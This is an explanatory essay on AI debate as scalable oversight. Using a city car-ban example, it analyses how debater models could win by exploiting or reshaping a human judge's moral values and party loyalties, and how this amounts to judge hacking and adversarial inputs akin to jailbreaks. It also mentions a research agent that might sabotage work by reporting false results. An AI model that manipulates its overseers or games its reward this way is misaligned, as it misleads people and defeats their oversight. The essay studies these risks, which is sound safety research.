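# AI debaters and the moral values and political identities of their judges

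## AI debate, its judges, and the difference between exploiting and changing their values

AI debate is a method of training AI systems in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question, a judge picks the winner, and the winner receives the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) because people can reward good work only if they can recognise it, and capable systems will increasingly produce work whose flaws people cannot see. A rival system rewarded for finding those flaws might point them out. Researchers consider debate a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

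Most debate experiments have used questions with known answers, in mathematics, science or reading comprehension. But many questions people want help with also depend on their values. For example, whether a city should ban private cars from its centre depends partly on facts about air quality and trade, and partly on how much a person cares about clean air compared with the freedom to drive. A debater whose reward depends on the verdict has a reason to work out the judge's values and use them, fairly or unfairly, and may even have a reason to change them.

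### The debate game

In the 2018 version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. Training repeats this over many questions. Usually one model plays both sides, and each verdict shifts it slightly towards the kind of statement that won. After training, the system can skip the debate and show the user only an opening answer.

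*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete version of the reward. One player solves a mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker language model votes eight times on whether the solver should win. If the solver gets a fraction *r* of the votes, its reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so with six votes out of eight the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. As in every version of debate, the reward depends only on the judge's opinion, not on the correct answer.

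Irving and colleagues argue that this game should produce honest answers because it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend a false statement against everything connected with it, while the opponent can attack the weakest connection. In their example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The exchange narrows to one point that the judge can assess without surveying all the merits of both places. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

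The proposal's mathematical argument treats the judge as a simple algorithm that can do only a modest amount of computation (polynomial time). If this judge checks one system's answer directly, it can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. The same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger, if it referees a debate between perfect players. The proof requires that the judge can check the last step of the debate without error. A dispute over whether the car ban would hurt shops might end in such a step, with both sides pointing at one figure in a survey, but there is no such step in a dispute over whether quiet streets matter more than the freedom to drive.

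In Irving and colleagues' one experiment, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw only six pixels in all. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They conceded that a reader could accept such results and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, and they asked whether arguments would move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with.

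To test whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one assigned answer and the judge can question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats consultancy as a simulation of ordinary training from human feedback, where a person rates one system's output and no opponent challenges it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is also in the position of a consultancy judge.

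### Who the judge is

Irving and colleagues originally proposed a human judge, but because human time is expensive, they also planned to train models to predict human verdicts and decide most debates. Developers could check such a model by showing the same debate to it and to a person. A third kind of judge, now common in training, is a general-purpose language model that nobody has trained to predict particular people's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the DeepMind paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the shift to the length of the work being judged. One attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which no person can judge quickly enough. They envision people designing the rules of debate and auditing the results instead of deciding each case. Some researchers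 also give the model a persona, and Rahman and colleagues (2025) compare such judges with human ones in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

The choice of judge matters for questions of value. A human judge has moral commitments and often a party affiliation. A model trained on people's verdicts will learn to favor whatever persuaded those people, including appeals they would later regret rewarding. A general-purpose language model doesn't vote, but it has leanings from its own training, and a debater can learn those as well as it can learn a person's.

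### Questions without an answer key

Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. They can detect it on mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers during training, and found that the match declined more slowly with debate than when a single system was trained against the same judge. Researchers cannot measure this for the car ban because it has no list of correct verdicts.

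Few debate experiments cover political and moral questions, mainly because judges' accuracy is hard to measure on them. Carro and colleagues wanted topics on which people hold prior beliefs and a correct answer exists, but found these hard to combine because the subjects people feel most strongly about often lack an agreed truth. They add that a shift in judges' opinions on a contested topic would not show that the judges had become better at judging. An earlier paper from the same group is an exception. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral dilemmas and opinion questions, where they could measure who persuaded the judge but not the judge's accuracy.

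One could reply that moral questions have right answers too and that judges miss them. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, leans this way when it lists "moral blind spots" among the systematic errors of human judges and assumes that every output has a quality that could in theory be known. *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, instead treats plural and contested values as a separate obstacle from biased judgement. The second treatment fits the car ban better, because two residents may agree on every forecast of traffic and pollution and still vote differently, and it is hard to say which of them has made an error.

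The usual substitute for an answer key is what people would think on reflection. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, define human values as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with allowance for differences between groups. Their target is the answer a person would give if she had been shown her biases, had access to all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as she liked. They call this condition reflective equilibrium, a term from moral philosophy. Debate needs only a weaker standard, reflective endorsement, which a verdict meets if the judge would still accept it after more time, more information and an account of how the debater persuaded her.

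The standard is vague in several places, most of which Irving and Askell acknowledge. It is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone shell. If no such agent exists, reflection may have no fixed end point, and a resident who reads the pollution figures before the shopkeepers' letters could reach a different conclusion from one who reads the letters first.

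Defining "suitably" is harder, because someone has to decide which of the judge's dispositions are biases that reflection should remove and which are values it should keep. Irving and Askell give in-group bias, favouring one's own people, as an example of an ethical bias. Yet many people regard loyalty to their own town as a duty and would not want it corrected.

Irving and Askell mostly discuss one person's values rather than a group's, but they expect individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing even after thorough reflection. When a question depends on such a disagreement, they suggest that an AI system either choose an action that is reasonable on both views or hold off while people deliberate further. This is sensible advice about irreversible steps, but it does little to settle the car ban, because holding off lets the cars stay, which is what one side wanted.

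### Moral foundations theory

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed moral foundations theory, according to which moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns that people and cultures weigh differently. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* gives the original five: care (protecting others from suffering), fairness (justice and equitable treatment), loyalty (allegiance to the group), authority (respect for hierarchy and rules) and purity (keeping what is sacred free of contamination). Liberals tend to put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives spread theirs more evenly. The main dispute is whether the questionnaire behind these findings measures the same thing everywhere. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable...*, found the five factors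 in data from 30 societies, but individual questions tracked those factors with different strength in Western and non-Western samples, which makes comparing scores risky. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* is less favourable and cites a 27-country study in which the five-factor model failed to converge. A newer questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality and seems to work better across cultures. The link with politics also varies. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, cite a meta-analysis that found correlations close to zero between the foundations and political orientation in Black samples. The theory therefore supplies useful names for what a debater might appeal to, but a debater that infers a judge's values from her party will be quite wrong about some judges.

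### Four ways to win the same verdict

Suppose the judge in the car-ban debate grew up in the city, is strongly loyal to it and usually votes conservative. The debater arguing for the ban has this information and can try to persuade her in at least four ways.

An AI debater arguing for a car ban in the main square can tell a judge who is loyal to her city that the square held the weekly market until traffic pushed it out, and that the ban would let the market return. If both statements are true, this is a legitimate appeal to her values, because her loyalty gives her a reason to want the market back and the ban would bring it back. The opponent can dispute either point, for instance by showing that the market closed because shoppers had gone elsewhere.

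Or it can tell her that most of the drivers who fill the square come from the suburbs and treat her city as their car park. Suppose suburban drivers are only a slim majority, and the rest are residents, some of them too frail to get there any other way. The debater hasn't lied, but it has turned her loyalty into resentment of outsiders, which has little to do with whether the ban would be good for the city. If she learned who the other drivers were, and that the debater chose this argument because people like her respond to it, she would take back her verdict. Exploiting a value means winning by appealing to a commitment the judge already has, in a way she would not endorse on reflection.

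A party cue is a cruder appeal, such as mentioning that the conservative leader on the council backs the ban. It gives no reason about cars or streets, and the debater needs to know only the judge's side, not her values. Responding to it can be sensible, because a busy judge may trust her party to have studied the question. But she may also respond because disagreeing would feel like deserting her party, and nobody can tell her reason from the verdict alone.

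The fourth way is to reshape the judge's values. The debater argues that attachment to a place is mere nostalgia and that a city should be judged by the health of its children, and it keeps arguing this until she ranks care above loyalty. Some weeks later she judges a debate about demolishing an old theatre to make room for a clinic, and she votes for the clinic, which she would not have done before. Exploiting a judge's values leaves them unchanged, whereas reshaping them also affects her verdicts on questions that nobody raised in the original debate.

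Legitimate appeals to a judge's values are hard to tell apart from exploitative ones, and better detection software would not change that. A moral argument gives a judge reason to agree only if it appeals to something she cares about, so fitting an argument to her values cannot be what makes it exploitative. Good teachers and advocates do this all the time. Psychologists who study it in politics call it moral reframing when a speaker presents a position in terms of its opponents' values, and they have used survey experiments to measure how much it persuades people.

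Motive does not distinguish the two cases either. The debater chose both the market and the suburban drivers because it expected those arguments to win. The wording may not distinguish them either. The same remark about suburban drivers would be a fair argument for a judge who already knew about the frail residents, thinks a city owes its own people more than it owes commuters, and would endorse the remark after a year's thought.

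The remaining question is what this judge would say if she knew more. The opposing debater can supply part of the answer by mentioning the residents who drive, an advantage debate has over consultancy, where nobody has an interest in mentioning them. But the opponent's reward also depends on the verdict, so if a rival appeal to loyalty wins more often than a patient correction, training will favour the appeal. Telling the judge how the debater persuaded her is also an uncertain remedy. She may not mind, reasoning that any competent advocate would appeal to what she cares about, or she may take offence at the tactic and reject a sound argument with it.

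The standard works even less well when a debater changes a judge's values. Such a change is not wrong in itself. A judge who hears for the first time what exhaust fumes do to an asthmatic child may come to care more about such children, and be glad of it. But if she is asked afterwards whether she endorses the change, she will judge it by her new values. A debater that changed her values thoroughly would get her sincere approval, whatever methods it used. A fairer test would also consider what kinds of influence she would have agreed to beforehand, though few people have worked out what they would accept.

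How much a debater can change a judge's values depends on the judge. Kenton and colleagues used a language model with frozen parameters, so a debater could exploit its leanings thousands of times without altering them beyond a single transcript. A person's values can change over weeks of judging debates, and a model that imitates people will reflect those changes if developers retrain it on their newer verdicts. Irving and colleagues treated each debate as an independent game and argued that, because the games are zero-sum, remembering past debates would not change the best way to play. That argument requires the judge's values to stay the same across debates.

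## Theoretical arguments about what winning rewards when the judge has biases

A judge can reward the wrong things even if her values never change. Suppose the judge of the car-ban debate keeps the same loyalty to the city and to her party through thousands of debates. Her verdicts may still depend partly on the quality of the arguments and partly on which debater seems to be on her side. A simple model makes it easier to see what a debater would learn from her.

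### A judge who responds to merit and to identity

The model is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Call the debaters A and B. The merit gap, *m*, is how much better A's case is than B's, counting everything the judge would still find persuasive on reflection, including fair appeals to her values. The identity-appeal gap, *s*, is how much more A gains than B from appeals she would disown on reflection. The chance that she picks A is

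P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*m* + *s*))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *m* + *s* is zero, each side wins half the time. With a merit gap of 1 and no identity appeals, A wins 73% of the time. If B then adds an identity appeal worth 1.5, the sum falls to −0.5 and A wins only 38% of the time, although the merits haven't changed. To get back to 73%, A needs either a merit gap of 2.5 or an equally strong appeal of its own.

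Unlike a tired judge's random errors, a steady bias of 1.5 towards one side does not average out over many debates. A debater that sees more verdicts learns the bias more precisely.

Having an opponent can also help in this model. If both debaters make identity appeals of equal strength, the appeals cancel and A is back at 73%. In consultancy, only one adviser speaks, so there is no opposing appeal to cancel the adviser's. But debaters rarely have equally strong appeals available. If the conservative leader on the council backs the car ban, only one debater can use that party cue on a conservative judge. Debaters also have a limited number of statements, so each one A uses to match an appeal leaves one fewer for air quality or trade.

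Real judges don't simply add an argument's merits to its appeal to their biases. If a judge notices that a debater is flattering her, she may turn against it, and the flattery then lowers its chance of winning. Or her identity may determine whether she considers the merits at all, in which case a strong argument for the side she opposes gains the debater almost nothing.

### Why training raises whichever term is cheaper

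The debater's reward depends on the sum of the two terms and does not show which one produced it. In an even debate, raising either term by 0.1 lifts the chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%. Training moves the model towards whatever raised its reward, so the result depends on how easily the model can raise each term. Suppose that A now wins 38% of the time, and that a round of training can add 0.1 by improving its evidence or 0.25 by fitting its wording more closely to the judge's loyalties. A would need five rounds of better evidence to get back to an even chance, or two rounds of better wording.

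The effort it takes to win with true arguments or with identity appeals changes as training goes on. There are only so many true and relevant things to say about a car ban, and the debater with the weaker case runs out of them sooner. Identity appeals may run out too, since a judge will eventually get annoyed by hearing about her home town. Nobody has measured whether debaters run out of true arguments or effective identity appeals first.

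Irving and colleagues argued that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which in effect assumes that debaters can win more easily on merit than by deceit. They may well be right about lies, but an appeal to the judge's identity need not contain one. The remark about suburban drivers, for example, was true, so an opponent has no false statement to refute, and the judge may already have taken sides.

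*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar pressure on AI agents that do safety research. Optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training against a debate judge would have the same effect, because appeals she recognises as manipulation lose and those she doesn't recognise remain. A trained debater might therefore sound less partisan than an untrained one while relying more on the judge's partisanship.

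### A debate protocol that allows for human error

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes one way the rules of debate could compensate for a judge who is sometimes wrong. It treats the human judge as an oracle, the term in complexity theory for a black box that answers questions. An ideal procedure would break a hard problem into an enormous tree of smaller questions and ask the human every question at the ends of the branches. That is too many questions to ask in practice, so in debate the human answers only a few of them, which the debaters select.

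Irving assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. In his protocol, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Before the argument starts, Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions, which may make up no more than ε of the distribution. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other.

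If ε is 1% and there are 10,000 equally likely questions, Bob can mark 100 of them. If Alice's case for the car ban depends entirely on whether a survey of shopkeepers was fair, Bob marks that question and wins. Alice needs enough separate lines of support that no choice of 100 questions defeats them all. Irving shows that, when both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument is robust to errors on an ε fraction of questions. This guards against human error because Bob could have marked the very questions the human gets wrong, so a case that survives every possible set of rewritten answers would also survive the correction of those mistakes.

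A rule covering every possible question is too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. He would first sample questions from μ to check that Cliff does not reject too many. He concedes that Cliff might have to work out a lot in advance, and he is unsure what the method guarantees once the debaters have realistic limits.

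Alice's lines of support also have to be actually independent. Five arguments that all depend on the judge's affection for the old market will all fail if that affection has misled her. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the online version of the 2026 paper on safety research, expresses doubt that existing debate protocols will work for hard-to-supervise tasks, because these protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

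#### Which questions count

The choice of μ can greatly change the judge's error rate. μ could be the natural distribution of questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Suppose that 1% of ordinary questions set the judge's loyalty against the evidence, and that she gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Her error rate is 1% on the natural distribution, but if debaters learn to steer half of all debates towards such questions, it is 50% on the induced distribution.

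Irving himself warns of this gap. He notes that developers can always observe the induced distribution in the trained debaters' behaviour, but it is still an assumption that the judge rarely errs on either distribution.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI alignment, asked in a comment on Irving's post how anyone would decide what ε should be. Many of the questions that developers would want a human to answer have no correct answers to compare with the human ones, so Dai could not see how an experiment would verify the error rate. Irving gave two partial answers. Sometimes developers can get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams with more expertise and more time, which gives them some idea of ε if they also know μ. Otherwise they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it a little. Irving admitted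 that this option "isn't amazing", since it bases ε on competitiveness instead of safety.

Spending more on judges helps with some errors but not others. A team with a month to study a proposed car ban in a city will catch a misread traffic figure. But if all its members grew up in the city, they may share the judge's resentment of suburban drivers, and their agreement will make the error rate look lower than it is. A jury of people on opposing sides might do better, though using one would change the format of the debate.

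Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy, but doubted how relevant it was. In the analogy, an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop replaces the human, and Alice and Bob argue about one program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers bear on that program, so Bob can rewrite every relevant answer, and Alice can establish only what she could have proved without the oracle. Irving's reply did not address the analogy.

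The analogy seems to fit the car ban well. Questions about what one city owes its residents are a tiny share of everything people judge, so if ε is measured over all human questions, Bob can overrule the judge on every question of this kind. The protocol would then be safe but useless on this subject. Developers could instead measure ε over car-ban questions alone, which would give Alice a chance again. But the judge's loyalty may distort far more than 1% of her answers to those questions, so the assumption that her errors are rare would probably be false.

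A third participant, RogerDearnaley, thought the proposal needed a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Some of these conditions produce mostly random mistakes, but manipulation may produce very directed and predictable ones, and identity appeals are like manipulation in this respect. Irving's protocol is meant for errors whose location is unknown, and he hopes that other methods can deal with the rest. The UK AI Security Institute has suggested one such method, which is to let debaters block types of claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. That could work for a known fallacy about statistics. In the car-ban debate, however, blocking every claim that touches on loyalty to the city would also remove considerations that the judge, on reflection, thinks she ought to weigh.

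### Adversarial inputs to moral judgement

An adversarial input is one altered, often imperceptibly, to make a machine learning model err. For example, tiny changes to a few pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. If human moral judgement has inputs like these, training debaters against a human judge would amount to a search for them, and the identity term in the logistic model could become very large.

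Dai raised a version of this worry in the comments on a UK AISI post that sets out a safety case for debate (a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting). He feared that debate would push human judges, or models that simulate them, outside the range of questions they can handle. A judge might meet a type of question she has never considered and give a confused answer. Or a debater might find a strange input that works on her the way a jailbreak works on a chatbot. Dai thinks people cope with unfamiliar questions by doing philosophy, which is slow.

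Irving broadly agreed. He hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when debaters' questions stray too far from those on which people are usually right, though a system that does this too often would not be competitive. He also suggested formalising parts of a subject so that fewer questions depend on human judgement. Dai doubted that this would work in philosophy, where promising formal theories have turned out to be flawed. He added that human philosophy seems path dependent, because people accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. He thought the process was fragile and probably could not withstand much outside optimisation.

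Irving answered with the example of Newtonian physics, which is wrong in extreme conditions but useful in ordinary ones. Physicists began to see its limits long before they had relativity or quantum theory to replace it. Debaters might likewise be able to argue that a question lies beyond the range where human judgement is reliable, even if nobody yet knows the right answer. This seems harder in ethics than in physics, because a judge swayed by her loyalties gets no sign of error comparable to an unexpected measurement.

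One way psychologists can detect errors in moral judgement without knowing the right answer is to describe the same choice in two ways and see whether people judge it differently. In the best-known case, from Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it. If the two descriptions are equivalent and the answers conflict, at least one answer is wrong, but the experiment cannot show which.

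*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants in total. The experiments compared moral judgements of options described by their good outcomes with judgements of the same options described by their bad outcomes. When each participant saw only one description, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, or half a standard deviation. The effect was somewhat larger for the original disease problem (0.55) than for all other scenarios (0.46), and it was about as strong when no lives were at stake as when they were.

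The published results almost certainly exaggerate the effect. Small studies with weak effects were missing from the literature, and a suspicious number of results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance. After McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical missing results to correct for this, the estimate fell to 0.22.

Multiplying *d* by about 1.8, a standard conversion, puts these effects on the scale of the logistic model. The uncorrected effect becomes 0.91 and the corrected one 0.40. If only B used such a frame, A's chance of winning with a merit gap of 1 would fall from 73% to 52% on the uncorrected estimate, and to 65% on the corrected one. This is rough, because answering a survey differs from judging a debate, but it suggests that the average frame is much weaker than the invented appeal worth 1.5. But results varied widely between experiments, and a debater would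 learn to use the most effective frames rather than average ones.

Framing may still influence a judge when an opponent offers the other description. McDonald and colleagues also found framing effects in the smaller group of experiments where each participant saw both versions at some point. But those participants did not read the two versions as rival statements in one exchange, as a debate judge would.

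Some philosophers and psychologists object that the descriptions are not equivalent. A speaker who chooses to mention the survivors may be hinting at which option she favours, and it can be sensible to respond to that hint. McDonald and colleagues accept that whether descriptions are equivalent has to be settled case by case, but argue that framing effects still show unreliability wherever they are.

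Even taken at face value, the framing experiments leave most of the analogy with adversarial examples unproved. An attack on an image classifier can often make it give nearly any label the attacker chooses. Framing shifts the average answer of a group, usually in one known direction, and McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether everyone shifts a little or a few people shift a lot. The experimenters also wrote their descriptions by hand instead of running an automated search for the wording most likely to change a particular person's mind, so these studies cannot show how well such a search would work. Unlike a frozen classifier, people can also defend themselves by stopping, asking a friend or coming back to the question the next day.

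The analogy is stronger when the judge is a model that predicts human verdicts, because such a judge is a neural network that a debater can query millions of times. The model may also have weaknesses that no human shares, so a debater could win by exploiting them without finding a flaw in human moral judgement.

### The safety case leaves out value judgements

The most detailed argument for the safety of debate avoids these problems by limiting the questions it covers. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to be honest and continues the training while the agent works. The sketch covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as how to design a memory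 cache for an agent, and excludes questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements".

One reason for the restriction is that the argument depends on good human input, meaning that human judges, or models that simulate them, reward correct answers reliably enough. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out in training but worries about systematic ones, such as those that arise when a claim plays on the judge's biases or emotions. It thinks moral and emotional biases are probably less common in AI research than elsewhere, but still expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues similarly warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight generally.

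The restriction is reasonable for a first attempt and does not imply that debate fails on value questions, but it means that this safety case does not support using debate to decide the car ban. The restriction may be hard to maintain even within AI research. In the imagined company, a copy of the system also helps staff prioritise research directions, and whether to work on a likely but modest harm or an unlikely catastrophe depends partly on values.

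Exploration guarantees, another part of the safety case, would make matters worse if developers applied them to value questions with a biased judge. Buhl and colleagues want these guarantees as evidence that the debaters have not passed up strategies that would earn them much more reward. This protects against a debater that deliberately hides a good counterargument. But if identity appeals win, a thorough search will find them. UK AISI accepts the general point that more exploration does not necessarily help when the reward is bad.

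### Manipulation and recursive debate

One commenter on UK AISI's post doubted that debate between superhuman systems would reward honesty. The commenter expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" rather than two debaters who settle into conveying subtle truths. The safety case assumes a system that is only slightly superhuman, but the commenter also doubted that there would be much of a period in which AI was capable enough to help but not yet radically superhuman.

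One of the safety case's authors replied that they were also unsure and wanted to see experiments with better debaters, but thought recursive debate would make honesty more likely to win. In recursive debate, a debater breaks its claim into subclaims, the other side picks one to attack, and they repeat this until only a small question is left for the judge. A debater can lose the whole debate over one inconsistency or manipulative move, and cannot hide it among many other claims. The authors also told another commenter, Charlie Steiner, that small questions are probably easier for people to judge.

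This should help when a factual dispute has become a matter of identity. "Did takings in the shops around the square fall in the year after the ban?" gives a debater fewer ways to exploit the judge's biases than "Should this city stand up to commuters?", because even a judge who dislikes commuters can check the answer against a table of takings.

In recursive debate, debaters pick the subclaim they are most likely to win, which depends on the judge's biases as well as on merit. Suppose A's case has five subclaims, each with a merit gap of 1 in A's favor, and B can offset these gaps by 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 by appealing to the judge's identity. If the judge saw one subclaim at random, A would win 62% of the time. If B picks the subclaim where its appeal is strongest, A wins 38% of the time. Recursion thus lets a single weak point decide the debate, even if the weakness comes from the judge's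 bias rather than from A's argument.

Breaking up the question can also hide a change of meaning. UK AISI notes that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims, and that a judge who sees only the final question could miss it. Debaters have many chances to do this with moral words. For example, a debater could use "fair" to mean equal treatment when discussing who may enter the square, and reward in proportion to contribution when discussing who pays for the roads. Some protocols catch such inconsistencies through cross-examination, but the safety case's example protocol does not.

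Recursion doesn't help settle the part of the dispute that depends on values, since no table of takings shows how much quiet streets matter. Another commenter on the safety case argued that such questions are a separate problem from making debate work. In the commenter's view, debate is supposed to help people reach true answers that exist but take a lot of computation to find. Ethical questions are among those that have no true answer, the commenter held, so people have to weigh their intuitions against one another to discover what they want. The commenter shared Dai's fear that humanity could lose most of the value of the future by choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation, but thought this had no bearing on debate as a technical project.

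That is a fair way to divide a research programme, as long as developers use debate only on questions of fact. A debate about the car ban is itself moral deliberation, and both speakers earn their reward by getting the judge to agree. If the question has no true answer, she cannot be wrong in the sense that Irving's ε requires, but she can still reach a verdict that she would take back if she knew how the debater had won it.

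## Survey experiments on moral appeals

The strengths of the appeals in the logistic model were invented, but psychologists have measured how much real moral appeals persuade people. In a typical experiment, American volunteers state their politics, read a short article that defends a policy by appealing to a moral value, and rate their support for the policy. Experimenters assign the articles at random, so they can attribute a large enough difference in support between the groups to the articles. Many of these experiments test moral reframing, which the car-ban debater used when it appealed to a conservative judge's loyalty to her city.

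### Arguing from the other side's values

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, found that American opinion pieces and public-service videos mostly defend the environment in terms of harm and care, which liberals stress more than conservatives do. To see whether conservatives would respond better to appeals to purity, they recruited 308 people through Craigslist. One group read about the destruction of nature and the need to protect it. Another read about how contaminated nature had become and the need to clean it, beside pictures of a forest covered in garbage and a person drinking dirty water, and a third read a history of neckties.

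Conservatives who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on a scale of environmental attitudes than conservatives who read about harm, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Liberals scored about the same whichever text they read. Conservatives in the purity group also expressed more belief in global warming. Disgust at the text statistically accounted for part of each difference, including the one on global warming, although disgust at garbage is not evidence about the climate. Feinberg and Willer suggested two other explanations but did not test them. Conservatives may have found an argument from purity more logical, or they may have taken its writer for a fellow conservative, in which case the article would have worked somewhat like a party cue.

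*From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) extended the method to four other disputes and to liberal readers. The last column of the table shows how much more, on a scale from 1 to 5, the usual opponents of each position supported it after reading the reframed article.

| Position | Participants | Reframed argument | Comparison article | Added support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act | 258 | Purity: uninsured people mean more infected and unclean Americans | The usual fairness argument | 0.38 (conservatives) |
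| High military spending | 306 | Fairness: the military helps poor people to advance | The usual loyalty and authority argument | 0.52 (liberals) |
| Same-sex marriage | 261 | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans | A history of skiing | 0.52 (conservatives) |
| English as the official language | 278 | Fairness: immigrants who learn English face less discrimination | A history of neckties | 0.42 (liberals) |

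These shifts are about a tenth of the scale. Readers seem to have shifted because they felt the position fit their values. For example, liberals who read that the military helps poor people came to see the military as promoting fairness, which explained part of the increase in their support.

The arguments in the table vary widely in quality. If military service does help poor people advance, a liberal has a reason to value it that she could endorse on reflection. The health-care article appealed to disgust at people who are ill, and a conservative might be ashamed to learn that this had moved her. Feinberg and Willer measured only whether support rose, so both articles count as successes, as they would under a debate reward.

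Feinberg and Willer's results for conservatives are also better evidence about people slightly right of centre than about committed conservatives. The samples leaned liberal, and Feinberg and Willer estimated the conservative response at one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. In the health-care experiment, that point is 4.7 on a scale where 4 means moderate and 7 means very conservative.

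Voelkel and Feinberg (2017), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, applied the technique to voting intentions in the 2016 American presidential election, which are closer to a judge's verdict. Their first experiment had 397 participants, including 85 conservatives. Conservatives who read that Donald Trump had dodged the draft and behaved disloyally towards his country put their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100 on average, compared with 75 for those who read that he discriminated against Muslims. With so few conservatives, the estimated difference is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 6 to 32 points).

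The second experiment, with 392 participants, gave weaker results. Liberals put their likelihood of voting for Hillary Clinton at 63 after reading that she took millions from Wall Street banks while other Americans suffered, and at 76 after reading that she had failed soldiers in Benghazi. But which message liberals read made no difference to how easily they could accept her as president, and Voelkel and Feinberg could not show that liberals and conservatives differed in which message lowered their likelihood of voting for her. Neither experiment included a group that read no attack, so the matched message may have lowered support or the mismatched one may have raised it. The messages also cited different facts, so a conservative who cared about the draft story may have responded to the accusation itself, whatever value it appealed to.

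### Why people rarely argue this way

Few people reframe their arguments unprompted. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to accept same-sex marriage, and offered effective writers a chance at a $50 bonus. 9% appealed to a value that conservatives stress, while 34% attacked one. Of 84 conservatives who argued to liberals that English should be the official language, 8% appealed to a liberal value. But when other participants compared a reframed argument with an ordinary one, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the reframed one as more persuasive.

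Some people refuse to use a morally reframed argument even when given one. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) asked 249 American liberals to imagine opening a workshop for conservatives with one of two environmental messages, one patriotic and one liberal. They chose the patriotic message 73% of the time, mainly because they expected it to work. Participants who cared more about staying true to their own beliefs were more likely to choose the liberal message, and one wrote that the patriotic message "felt too disingenuous". Some who turned it down also thought it sounded pushy and would put conservatives off. Those who chose it felt slightly less comfortable with it than with the liberal one.

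Scruples like these restrain human advocates, but a reward for winning verdicts includes no penalty for violating them. Language models can write reframed arguments when told to, and a debater could learn to do so in training because such arguments win. The judge may be poorly prepared for this, because if her human opponents nearly always argue from their own values, she has had little practice at examining bad arguments that appeal to hers.

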